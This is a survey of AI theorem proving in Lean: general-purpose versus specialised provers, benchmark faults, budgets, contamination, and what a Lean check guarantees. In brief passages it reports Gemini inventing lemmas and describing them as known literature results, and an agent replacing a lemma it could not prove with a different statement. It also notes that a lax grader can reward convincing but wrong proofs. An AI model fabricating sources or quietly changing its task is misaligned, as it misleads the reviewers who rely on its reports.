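One successful run is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion that Zhao (2026) started on the same server, Myers suggested that each system should make many independent attempts at every problem. Researchers could then measure how often it succeeds and how long it takes, and see which approaches it finds.

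Li and colleagues ran MerLean-Prover eight times on each of four graduate-level theorems, and all 32 runs succeeded. For one theorem, the runs took between 3.3 and 4.4 hours and ended with an average of about 16 statements in the plan. In an earlier trial on the same theorem, the plan grew to 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours.

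## Whether provers need special training, or a formal language at all

LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent and MerLean-Prover, three agents built on general-purpose models, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained to write Lean, solved 11, so it is unclear what the training adds.

The argument for special training rests on three claims:

- Writing formal proofs is a separate skill, which general training does not give a model.
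- Models trained in this skill therefore solve more problems than general-purpose models.
- Even if general-purpose models can handle most problems, the hardest ones still call for a trained prover.

General-purpose models have almost certainly trained on parts of Mathlib, a public Lean library, though their developers do not publish how much. The dispute is whether the people who build a prover also have to train its model for formal proof.

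### Writing Lean as a separate skill

General-purpose models do badly when they have to write a whole proof without feedback. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude and Gemini models on 100 random PutnamBench problems. Each model solved only about 5% of them in 20 independent attempts. LEAP's developers had similar trouble with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

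Feedback from Lean makes a large difference. Patel (2025), in *The Three Horsemen*, gave ordinary coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a PutnamBench file containing `sorry`. A few lines of instructions told the agent to replace the `sorry` and compile the file. The best set-up solved 213 problems, and all the set-ups together solved 220, about a third of the benchmark. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover from earlier that year, had solved 86. Adding Lean tools, written advice or an informal proof made very little difference. The post is unfinished and does not yet include results for Google's agent.

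Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase, a simple loop in which a model can revise its proof up to 50 times, to test which parts of an agent matter. Returning Lean's error messages helped most, followed by letting the model keep notes on its failures, then library search. With Claude Opus 4.5, the loop solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run per problem. Hilbert, which includes a specialised prover, solved 55.9% on its first attempt but used about 1,880 million tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for AxProverBase. AxProverBase could also search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find, so its score is better evidence of skill at writing Lean than at discovering proofs.

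The loop did not help all models equally. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, which often tried to import files from old versions of Mathlib. Such imports caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and about 1% or less of the Claude models' errors. A better interface closed much of this apparent gap in Lean knowledge, which training could also close. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built at Meta in which the file already imports Mathlib and Lean immediately checks each small edit the model makes. With the same budget of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of the 100 problems in this loop and 18 in AxProverBase.

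General-purpose models with tools still failed on most graduate-level problems in early 2026. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 200 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams, with up to 40 rounds of library search and compilation. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 33.5%, and no other model proved more than 18.5%. The study included no specialised provers, so these low scores do not show that special training would have helped.

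### Trained and general-purpose models on the same problems

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised provers with general-purpose models on 150 exercises from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Tao's Lean version of the book builds many concepts from scratch instead of using Mathlib's definitions. *TaoBench* pairs each exercise with an equivalent version rewritten to use Mathlib's definitions. The specialised provers had 128 attempts per problem and the general-purpose models had eight.

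| Model | Kind | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | specialised | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | specialised | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general-purpose | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | general-purpose | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | general-purpose | 60.7% | 46.0% |

With Mathlib's definitions, the best specialised prover came first, but by less than three points and with 16 times as many attempts. With Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 scored higher. Specialised provers train mostly on Mathlib, which probably explains part of their drop, but not all of it, because DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model, lost almost as many points as Goedel-Prover-V2. The table also shows an advantage of special training, since a prover with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, kept up with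 some of the strongest general-purpose models of late 2025.

The weakness on unfamiliar material is greater in category theory, an abstract field that competitions do not cover. In *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark of 100 category theory problems, specialised provers solved almost none of the medium and hard ones, even with many attempts. AxProverBase proved 59% of the benchmark in one run, while the best of three specialised provers proved 9% in 32 attempts. The specialised provers had no feedback from Lean, so this comparison does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the model.

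Seed-Prover 1.5 does use Lean's feedback, so it is a better example for those who argue that provers need special training. It solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, 33 percentage points more than AxProverBase. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams, it solved 33% and AxProverBase solved 24%. It also had a much larger budget than AxProverBase, which cost an average of $12.60 per problem.

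General-purpose models passed these scores within a year. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, in a loop with Lean without training it for the task. It proved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems at an average of $0.17 each, including failed attempts. On VERINA, a benchmark of proofs about computer programs, it proved 188 of 189 statements (99.5%), while a prover trained for such proofs had reached 68.8%. On FATE-X, Moalla and colleagues' loop solved 43 problems with the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash and 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Leanstral 1.5, which Mistral specialised for Lean, had solved 34.

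These results show that people can build a prover from a general-purpose model without training it further. Such training might still help, since the general-purpose models are newer than most of the provers they beat. A fair test would train one of these newer models further on Lean and compare it with the original in the same loop.

### Who should prove the lemmas?

Special training might still help in a division of labour like Hilbert's, with a general-purpose planner and a specialised prover. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that instead uses inexpensive general-purpose models as provers. To choose among them, they tested seven models on 52 lemmas from four finished Lean projects, including proofs of the finite Ramsey theorem and of a standard result about loops on a circle. Each model had one attempt per lemma, with up to 80 turns and 30 minutes. In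 the table, long proofs are those that took people more than 15 lines, and the cost includes failed attempts.

| Model | Lemmas proved (of 52) | Lemmas with long proofs (of 13) | Cost per solved lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 52 | 13 | $0.08 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 51 | 12 | $0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 12 | $0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 12 | $0.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49 | 11 | $0.40 |
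| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | 10 | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | 10 | $0.22 |

The models differ far more in cost than in the number of lemmas they proved. Asher and colleagues warn that a single run is not enough to rank models that solved 49, 51 and 52 lemmas. Three failures of each DeepSeek model came from network or provider problems. The agents could have found the original proofs on the disk. Between three and eight solutions per model were identical to the originals, but these were all one to three lines long. Several models found most of them.

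The lemmas were also easier than a typical gap in a new proof, because people had already chosen the statements and put them in a workable order, and each model received all the material proved before its lemma. The study included no specialised prover, so it shows that cheap general-purpose models are good enough for such lemmas, but not whether they are better or cheaper than specialised ones.

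*AIProver* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence for special training. Its developers trained Leanstral 1.5 further and used it as a subagent that wrote Lean while Claude Code did the planning. On a test of formalising research mathematics, this raised Claude Code's success rate from 41.9% to 79.8%. The specialist alone reached 36.7%, less than Claude Code alone but more than GPT-5.6 Sol without an agent (25.2%). The developers improved the model and the program around it together, so not all of the gain comes from training. Even so, the result suggests that a specialist can greatly help a strong planner when the task involves more than a single ready-made theorem.

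### AlphaProof Nexus as a test case

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus allows a more direct test, because its developers built it both with and without a trained prover. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used it on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left open. They compared four agents, all built on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

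- **Basic agent:** Gemini edits a Lean file, and Lean checks it after every turn. If gaps remain at the end of a session, Gemini writes down what it has learned, and a new session continues from the file.
- **Basic agent with AlphaProof:** Gemini can also send gaps to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or nothing.
- **Evolutionary agent:** Several copies of Gemini share a pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks these by how plausible, clear and original they look, and the copies build on the pool.
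- **Full agent:** This combines AlphaProof with the shared pool.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements at the time. It solved nine for a few hundred dollars each, and experts then confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

Problem 125 shows how the general-purpose model and the trained prover worked together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, for all large N, the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N. Gemini guessed that they do not and split the proof into four goals. AlphaProof proved three but not the main one. Gemini then broke the main goal into smaller lemmas, using the large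 gaps that the sums leave where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. AlphaProof proved all the remaining goals.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the other agents on the nine solved problems, and the basic agent solved all nine. They report detailed costs for six. The full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the other four. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made a clear difference only on problem 125 and one part of problem 12, so the full agent's savings on problem 138 probably came from the shared pool, not from the trained prover.

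AlphaProof alone solved none of the problems, and neither did the basic agent with smaller Gemini models. A strong general-purpose model was thus the only essential part of the system, and the trained prover mainly saved money on a few problems.

The basic agent attempted only problems that the full agent had already solved, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave it 100 attempts at each of the nine, and it might have missed some of them with a realistic budget. It might also have solved problems that the full agent missed.

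Moalla and colleagues repeated part of the test with their own simple loop and the same Gemini model. On five of the six problems, one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full agent. On problem 125, all 16 attempts failed because Lean timed out while checking. This is the best remaining evidence that the hardest problems need more than a simple loop, but it is a single problem, and the timeouts make it hard to tell whether the model lacked the right idea or only an efficient way to write it in Lean.

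### Olympiad gold without Lean

In 2024, AlphaProof needed Lean to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a general-purpose model had solved problems 1 to 5 of the six, for a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Seed-Prover and Aristotle proved the same five problems in Lean. In 2026, models that write their proofs in prose reached full marks.

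Olympiad mathematics therefore does not need a formal language. Working in prose also meant that nobody had to translate the problems and the models did not need a separate program for geometry. But Lean is no longer an obstacle. In Moalla and colleagues' loop, GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six 2026 problems in Lean for about $8 per problem, starting from statements that Axiom had formalised. The strongest formal and informal systems typically run on the same kind of general-purpose model, according to Aarhus University, whose mathematician Gergely Bérczi was the first to use AlphaProof Nexus for research.

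### Searching without human graders

A team of experts can grade an olympiad's six problems, but a search over hundreds of open problems produces far more proofs than experts can read, and most of them are wrong. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which a model screened 700 Erdős conjectures in ordinary language and human experts then evaluated the results. Asher and colleagues cite its finding that 68.5% of 200 candidate solutions were fundamentally flawed.

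The experts had only nine Erdős proofs from AlphaProof Nexus's full agent to review, and they had to check the statements rather than the arguments. In several of the agent's failed attempts, Gemini relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as known results from the literature. In a prose proof, such a lemma looks like an ordinary citation that a reader has to look up, but in Lean it stays marked as `sorry` until someone proves it.

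A formal language may not be necessary, because a program can grade prose too. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes 245 undergraduate and graduate problems that models must solve in ordinary language, and its developers trained an automatic grader on a large set of expert judgements. How well this works depends on how often the model's proofs are correct. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 500 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones. If one is correct, it accepts that one and about 20 wrong ones, so an expert still has to read all the accepted proofs. Automatic grading may be good enough for problems that models usually solve, while Lean is most useful when success is rare.

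Lean's advantage also depends on its library, Mathlib. AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in areas that Mathlib covers well, such as combinatorics and number theory. Ganguly and colleagues tested their system on theorems about random processes. It proved 111 of the 114 theorems (97%) that needed only Mathlib or a few shared definitions, but 243 of the 336 (72%) that had to assume properties of objects missing from Mathlib. A model writing a proof in prose can use such objects without anyone formally defining them first.

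### A reliable signal for training

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a grader that sometimes accepts wrong proofs can teach a model to write convincing but wrong ones. Lean's kernel does not have this weakness, so AlphaProof could train without human graders.

Lean can check each step of a proof as well as the final result. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) tested whether rewarding individual steps helps. Step rewards raised a specialised prover's score on miniF2F by 2.5 points, with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 1.2 points when only finished proofs were rewarded. The difference is about three problems, and the gains were smaller still for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

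The olympiad results in prose suggest that models can learn to write good proofs without this signal. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published little about how they trained their 2025 models, and the training data may have included formal proofs.

A proof can also be formalized after it is found. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary language, solved the main case of Erdős problem 1051, about when certain infinite sums are irrational. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that later turned the resulting paper into 8,513 lines of Lean, with 111 lemmas and theorems and no gaps.

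## What benchmark scores measure

Since 2021, researchers have compared provers mainly by how many problems they solve on two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench. Both are sets of formally stated problems, and provers have now solved almost all of them. A higher score can mean that a prover has become better at mathematics, but it can also come from more attempts, a larger budget, a corrected problem statement, or a solution that the model saw in training.

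### miniF2F and its versions

miniF2F's 488 problems come from olympiads and from high-school and undergraduate courses, and specialists wrote the formal statements by hand. OpenAI's original release used Lean 3, and several groups have since moved the problems to Lean 4, the current version, and corrected some of them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, name five widely used versions and point out that papers often do not state which one they used.

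The versions contain different errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for common faults and, where possible, prove that a statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other. They proved 13 faults in an early Lean 4 port and none in the version by Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle. The true numbers may be higher, because the programs can flag suspicious patterns but cannot check whether a statement matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 equals 0, so a statement can look like the textbook problem but mean something else.

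In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Lean experts rewrite the 244 miniF2F test problems and repair about 15 errors. One problem, from the 1962 olympiad, is to find all real solutions of √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2. The miniF2F version requires a proof that every solution satisfies −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8, but omits half of the original task, which is to prove that every number in this range is a solution. The errors affect about 6% of the test set, and many provers' miniF2F scores differ by less than that.

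Errors in a benchmark's problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven faults from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. The smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved none of the faulty versions and three of the corrected ones, and a small Kimina-Prover went from none to two. Other faults make a problem easier. One statement in their audit asks for a proof of an inequality but omits the question of when equality holds. In their tests on ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook exercises, correcting such weakened statements lowered provers' scores.

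### PutnamBench, from one problem to all 672

Tsoukalas (2024) announced *PutnamBench*, a harder benchmark, on the Lean community's chat server in July 2024. A team at the University of Texas at Austin had formalised 640 Putnam problems dating from 1962 onwards by hand, in Lean and Isabelle, and some in Rocq. Team members checked one another's statements. They published no proofs, so that language models would be less likely to be trained on them.

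Users found the first suspicious statement within half an hour. It used Lean's syntax for an optional argument where the team had apparently meant a hypothesis. Another problem measured the area of a triangle in three-dimensional space by its volume, which is always zero. Several statements contained meaningless variables, because Lean by default creates a variable for an undeclared name. Joseph Myers commented that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement without also formalising a solution, and the team had written no solutions.

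Progress was slow at first. By March 2025 the best entry was Self-Play Theorem Prover, which solved eight problems with 4,096 attempts at each. Four general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved none with one attempt per problem. Their proofs often looked right but usually failed on syntax. Tsoukalas predicted that an agent could take first place with Claude 3.7 Sonnet if it revised its proofs using Lean's error messages. In December 2025 ordinary coding agents that Patel tested with newer models found 213 proofs, enough for third place.

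| Date | Prover | Problems solved | Limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods the Texas team tested, combined | 1 of 640 | – |
| March 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts |
| 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | – |
| Late 2025 | Aleph Prover, first run | 500 of 660 | $100 |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover, after second run | 637 of 672 | $300 |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover, after final run | 672 of 672 | $1,000, then $500 more |

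*PutnamBench* now has 672 statements in Lean, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Rocq. These totals change because the maintainers add problems, including those from each year's competition, so percentages from different years refer to slightly different sets.

Aleph Prover is a commercial system that its developer, Logical Intelligence, fine-tuned for proofs about computer code. The company's *Aleph prover* (2025) describes the first two runs, and its *Aleph prover* (2026) describes the complete result, which took first place on the official leaderboard on August 25, 2026. The average proof took about six hours, cost $74 and had 924 lines of Lean. Times ranged from two and a half minutes to more than 69 hours, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469. All 672 problems together cost about $49,700, including failed attempts.

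Aleph, which could also read the English problems, found 28 Lean statements that did not match them, about 4% of the total. People checked its proposed corrections, and the maintainers accepted all of them, including 15 by late December 2025, 17 months after the benchmark's release. Logical Intelligence does not report how many of the faulty statements were impossible to prove and how many were too easy, so the effect on earlier scores is unknown. Its cost figures also exclude Aleph's runs on these problems before the corrections.

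Scores at or near 100% do little to distinguish provers, but the provers can still differ in cost. Ganguly and colleagues' loop, which proved all but two of the problems, cost less than 1/400 as much per problem as Aleph. The corrected statements and cheaper models may explain some of this difference.

### Attempts and budgets

A model with a 1% chance of proving a problem in one attempt has about a 72% chance of proving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. For a benchmark of N problems, where pᵢ is the chance of proving problem i in one attempt, the expected score is

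pass@k = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

The number of attempts can change which of two provers scores higher. For example, a benchmark might have 100 problems, of which prover A can prove 40, each with a 50% chance per attempt, and prover B can prove 80, each with a 1% chance. With one attempt per problem, A solves 20 on average and B solves about one. With 128 attempts per problem, A solves 40 and B solves about 58. A score at a single number of attempts doesn't show both that A is more reliable and that B can prove more problems.

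A model's benchmark score depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.0% on the basic half of Lean-IMO-Bench when Kung and colleagues gave it 128 attempts per problem, but its score for a single attempt was 4.6%. It solved six of the 30 problems, and about 23% of its attempts at those six succeeded.

In the PutnamBench discussion, Jason Rute reported that success rates in his group's experiments grew roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed. The formula suggests this is because a problem with a chance p per attempt takes about 1/p attempts on average, so each doubling of k brings within reach problems with about half the chance per attempt. If the benchmark has similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, each doubling adds a similar number of solved problems until the problems run out. Rute wanted researchers to compare provers by how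 fast their scores grow as well as by their final scores. Will Sawin, a mathematician, objected that the growth must eventually slow down, so a prover whose score grows faster may not stay ahead, and he preferred to compare provers at the same budget.

For agents, it is unclear what counts as one attempt. In a discussion that Xue (2026) took part in on the same server, one user argued that the k in pass@k is no longer well defined, because a model can now compile a proof, read the errors and revise before it submits. Logical Intelligence launched Aleph once per problem in each run, which sounds like pass@1, but Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on one problem. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek et al., 2026) therefore reports both pass@k and refine@k, which counts rounds of revision instead of separate attempts.

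Money is a more useful measure for agents, although it depends on model providers' prices. Aleph's score rose from 500 to 672 when its developers raised its spending limit, but they also switched to more expensive models for the second run, so the gain can't be attributed to the larger budget alone. They decided after each run whether to try the remaining problems again and how much to spend on them. Myers raised the same issue when he asked who had chosen the budgets for Numina-Lean-Agent. A system that had to set its own limits in advance would probably solve fewer problems for the same money.

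### Finding the answer and proving it

Many competition problems ask contestants to find an answer, such as the largest value of an expression, and prove it correct. A formal statement usually has to contain the answer. miniF2F includes it for almost 200 of its 244 test problems, so the prover has less to do than a contestant did. PutnamBench leaves the answer blank in the 340 or so problems that ask for one and supplies it separately. The Texas team filled in the correct answers in its 2024 tests, so even the score of 1 out of 640 came from the easier form of the task.

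Testing provers without giving them the answer is hard, because Lean accepts any expression of the right type as an answer. In the PutnamBench discussion, Adam Topaz gave the example of a prover that must decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by choosing X in the statement "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X". The prover can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Mario Carneiro replied that the grader has to inspect the answer and accept only the literal values `True` and `False`. No such simple rule exists for numbers and sets. For example, a prover asked to solve an inequality can answer "the set of all x that satisfy the inequality", which is correct but only restates the problem.

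Liu, Yin and colleagues measured the effect of withholding answers. In their system, the open model gpt-oss-120b works out the answer in ordinary language and checks its reasoning. It then writes the answer into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 makes 32 attempts at a proof. For comparison, they gave Goedel-Prover-V2 the statement with the answer blank.

| Condition | PutnamBench (of 660) | miniF2F test (of 244) |
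|---|---|---|
| Answer supplied | 43 | 215 |
| gpt-oss-120b finds the answer | 36 | 201 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 has to find the answer | 23 | 57 |

With a separate model to find the answers, the prover lost only seven problems on PutnamBench and 14 on miniF2F. gpt-oss-120b found the right answer to 293 of the 340 PutnamBench problems that ask for one, but the system proved only 19 of them. For provers of that strength, writing the proof was therefore much harder than finding the answer. Goedel-Prover-V2 did far worse on its own, which the researchers attribute to its lack of training on statements with a blank answer. It also sometimes copied the problem's conditions into the blank, as in Topaz's example, and the researchers removed those proofs by hand.

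### Solutions in the training data

Solutions to most Putnam and olympiad problems have been on the web for years, so gpt-oss-120b may have memorized some of the answers it gave. This overlap between test problems and training data is called contamination, and Liu, Yin and colleagues could not rule it out. The developers of gpt-oss-120b and Goedel-Prover-V2 published the models' parameters but not their training data. Contamination makes it harder to tell whether a prover would do as well on a new problem. It does not make a score worthless, because a model trained on an English solution still has to write the Lean proof, which is often the harder part.

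The Texas team's decision not to publish Lean proofs protects against direct copying only if other groups also withhold theirs. Kung and colleagues have published LEAP's Lean solutions to Lean-IMO-Bench and the 2025 Putnam problems online. Anyone who tests a later model on those problems will have to ask whether the model trained on these solutions.

One remedy is to keep the problems secret. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the company Vals AI ranks models on 100 private graduate and advanced undergraduate problems in its benchmark ProofBench. A model has up to 40 turns per problem, and only a complete proof counts. But outsiders cannot check secret statements for errors, and they found many of the errors in PutnamBench. Another remedy is to keep adding problems. *Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, proposes a benchmark that is updated continually,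 because provers quickly reach the top of fixed ones. It has three modes that give the prover different amounts of mathematical guidance.

### Lean-IMO-Bench

Kung and colleagues built Lean-IMO-Bench because miniF2F and PutnamBench no longer separated strong systems. Mathematicians and olympiad medallists had vetted its 60 problems for an earlier benchmark of proofs in ordinary language. The basic half has eight problems each in algebra, combinatorics and number theory and six in geometry. The advanced half has eight each in algebra, combinatorics and geometry and six in number theory, and some of its problems are as hard as the hardest olympiad problems.

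Kung and colleagues chose problems that need long and unusual arguments but only elementary concepts, so that a prover does not spend its effort on the definitions of modern mathematics. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a prover can work with an advanced theory or navigate a large library. LEAP had already solved 42 of the 60 problems when the benchmark appeared.

### lean-eval

Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, runs a benchmark of much more advanced theorems, lean-eval. According to Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a problem should be hard, usually have a published proof, and need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib. Some of the statements are very short:

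```lean
theorem mandelbrot_connected : IsConnected Mandelbrot := by
  sorry
```

This theorem, by Adrien Douady and John Hubbard, states that the Mandelbrot set is in one piece. Other theorems in the benchmark include the existence of exotic spheres in seven dimensions and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025. The organisers wanted most problems to be too hard for public models at launch. They usually dropped a candidate problem if Aristotle could solve it in one query, so Aristotle's score on the benchmark understates its ability.

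Anyone can submit a solution to Lean FRO's *lean eval*, which counts a problem as solved if Comparator accepts the file. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the leaderboard with 45 solved problems, apparently out of 112. By late November 2026 the benchmark had grown to what appears to be 304 problems. Axiom Prover then led with 264, which would be 87%, and a team called Humanfia was second with 262. Most of these theorems use mathematics far beyond that of a Putnam problem, though some are easier, such as the finite Ramsey theorem.

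Humanifa's leaderboard score measures a combination of models, software and human guidance, not a single model. The leaderboard lists the entry as "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", but the team says this label is old. It produced its recent proofs with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models. Agents wrote the proofs, but people built the program that coordinates the agents and often prepared notes on the proof strategy, the relevant papers and a few lemmas. Some proofs also used Lean code from other projects.

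Lean-eval also puts no limit on human help or cost. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes an accepted solution of about 28,600 lines, for which a person gave strategic guidance and restarted the system after failures. The system's developers call it an assisted proof and don't report its cost or how long it took. In July 2026, Lean FRO reported a submission of 1.2 million lines, also written with people involved. A place on the leaderboard shows what people and machines have proved together, but not how much of the work the machines did.

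Lean FRO states that the benchmark does not try to measure whether code is readable or reusable, and some solutions are neither. Humanfia's proof of a 2013 theorem about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces originally had 5,271 Lean files, which the team merged into 1,083 so that the check would finish within the time limit. Checking took two hours and 47 minutes on four processor cores. Its proof that a relative of the Mandelbrot set is not path-connected took up about 470 megabytes compressed, mostly numerical data for Lean to check, before the team reduced it to 27 megabytes. Mathematicians could cite either theorem, but they would learn little by reading the proof, and a library such as Mathlib would need a much shorter one.

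Other recent benchmarks measure some of what lean-eval leaves out. According to *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), miniCTX tests provers on theorems inside real Lean projects, where they have to use the preceding definitions and lemmas. TheoremBench includes supporting theorems along with each main one to show how far a prover got. *AutoformBench* (2026) uses lean-eval's files and checks, and gives the agent textbook material to formalise. The target statements are already in Lean, and the grader checks only whether the agent's proofs are complete.

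## What it means that a proof was checked by computer

A benchmark counts a problem as solved when Lean accepts the file. For a new theorem, readers also want to know whether it is true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to get from one to the other in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post with four questions to ask about a collection of Lean code, especially if a model wrote it. Turned into premises, they are:

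1. The formal statement means what the mathematician intended.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and uses only accepted axioms.
4. The kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.

If all four hold, the theorem is as certain as Lean's axioms and rules of logic, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

One premise can fail while the others hold. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives an example from a website written by instances of a language model. The instances applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved.

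### Does the statement mean what it should?

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, it is aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a definition that doesn't require a, b and c to be positive expresses a false statement, with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 as a counterexample. Lean still compiles it, because a definition only has to be well formed.

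This mistake would make the statement impossible to prove, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author had added the conditions b > 0 and, by mixing up two letters, c ≤ a. Then cⁿ is at most aⁿ, which is less than aⁿ + bⁿ, so the statement can be proved in a few lines. Lean would accept the proof, and the result would still be named Fermat's Last Theorem in the file.

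A Lean expert can check a two-line statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Mathlib lacks the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, so a formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty. The theorem lists all the groups from which every finite group is built. The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which are among some 250,000 lines that the file imports from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The 5,600 lines define most of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

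He considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof does not rule out that kind of error. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture has no such evidence, because nobody has proved it.

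### The OpenAI release of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, or one in eight, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement.

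OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete and included what it had. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Buzzard has no reason to think the code in the release will fail his other tests, but as of November, nobody had run them systematically on many of the papers.

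### Statement errors in the Kakeya formalisation

Such errors arose during the formal proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. The team did much of the work with Numina Fuse, software from Asher and colleagues, who report that an agent could not prove one lemma and replaced its statement with a stronger one, which was not provable either. A mathematician caught the change in review. People later found three more errors: a hypothesis that nothing can satisfy, a Lean statement stronger than the informal one, and a false statement about a quotient.

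Reviewers missed at least one more error. The Lean version of Proposition 6.6 assumed that the convex hull of a family of tubes, the smallest convex set containing them, equals a plank, which is impossible. Claude Fable 5.1 identified the impossible hypothesis and proved the proposition from it alone. The team then corrected the statement, proved it, and showed that its hypotheses can hold.

Errors like these waste time, but they cannot make the main theorem false. If a lemma is false, no agent can prove it. If its hypotheses are impossible, an agent can prove it but never use it, because a later proof would first have to show that the hypotheses hold. To decide whether the main theorem is true, a person therefore has to read only its statement and the definitions it depends on. Anyone who wants to cite a lemma separately has to read that lemma's statement too.

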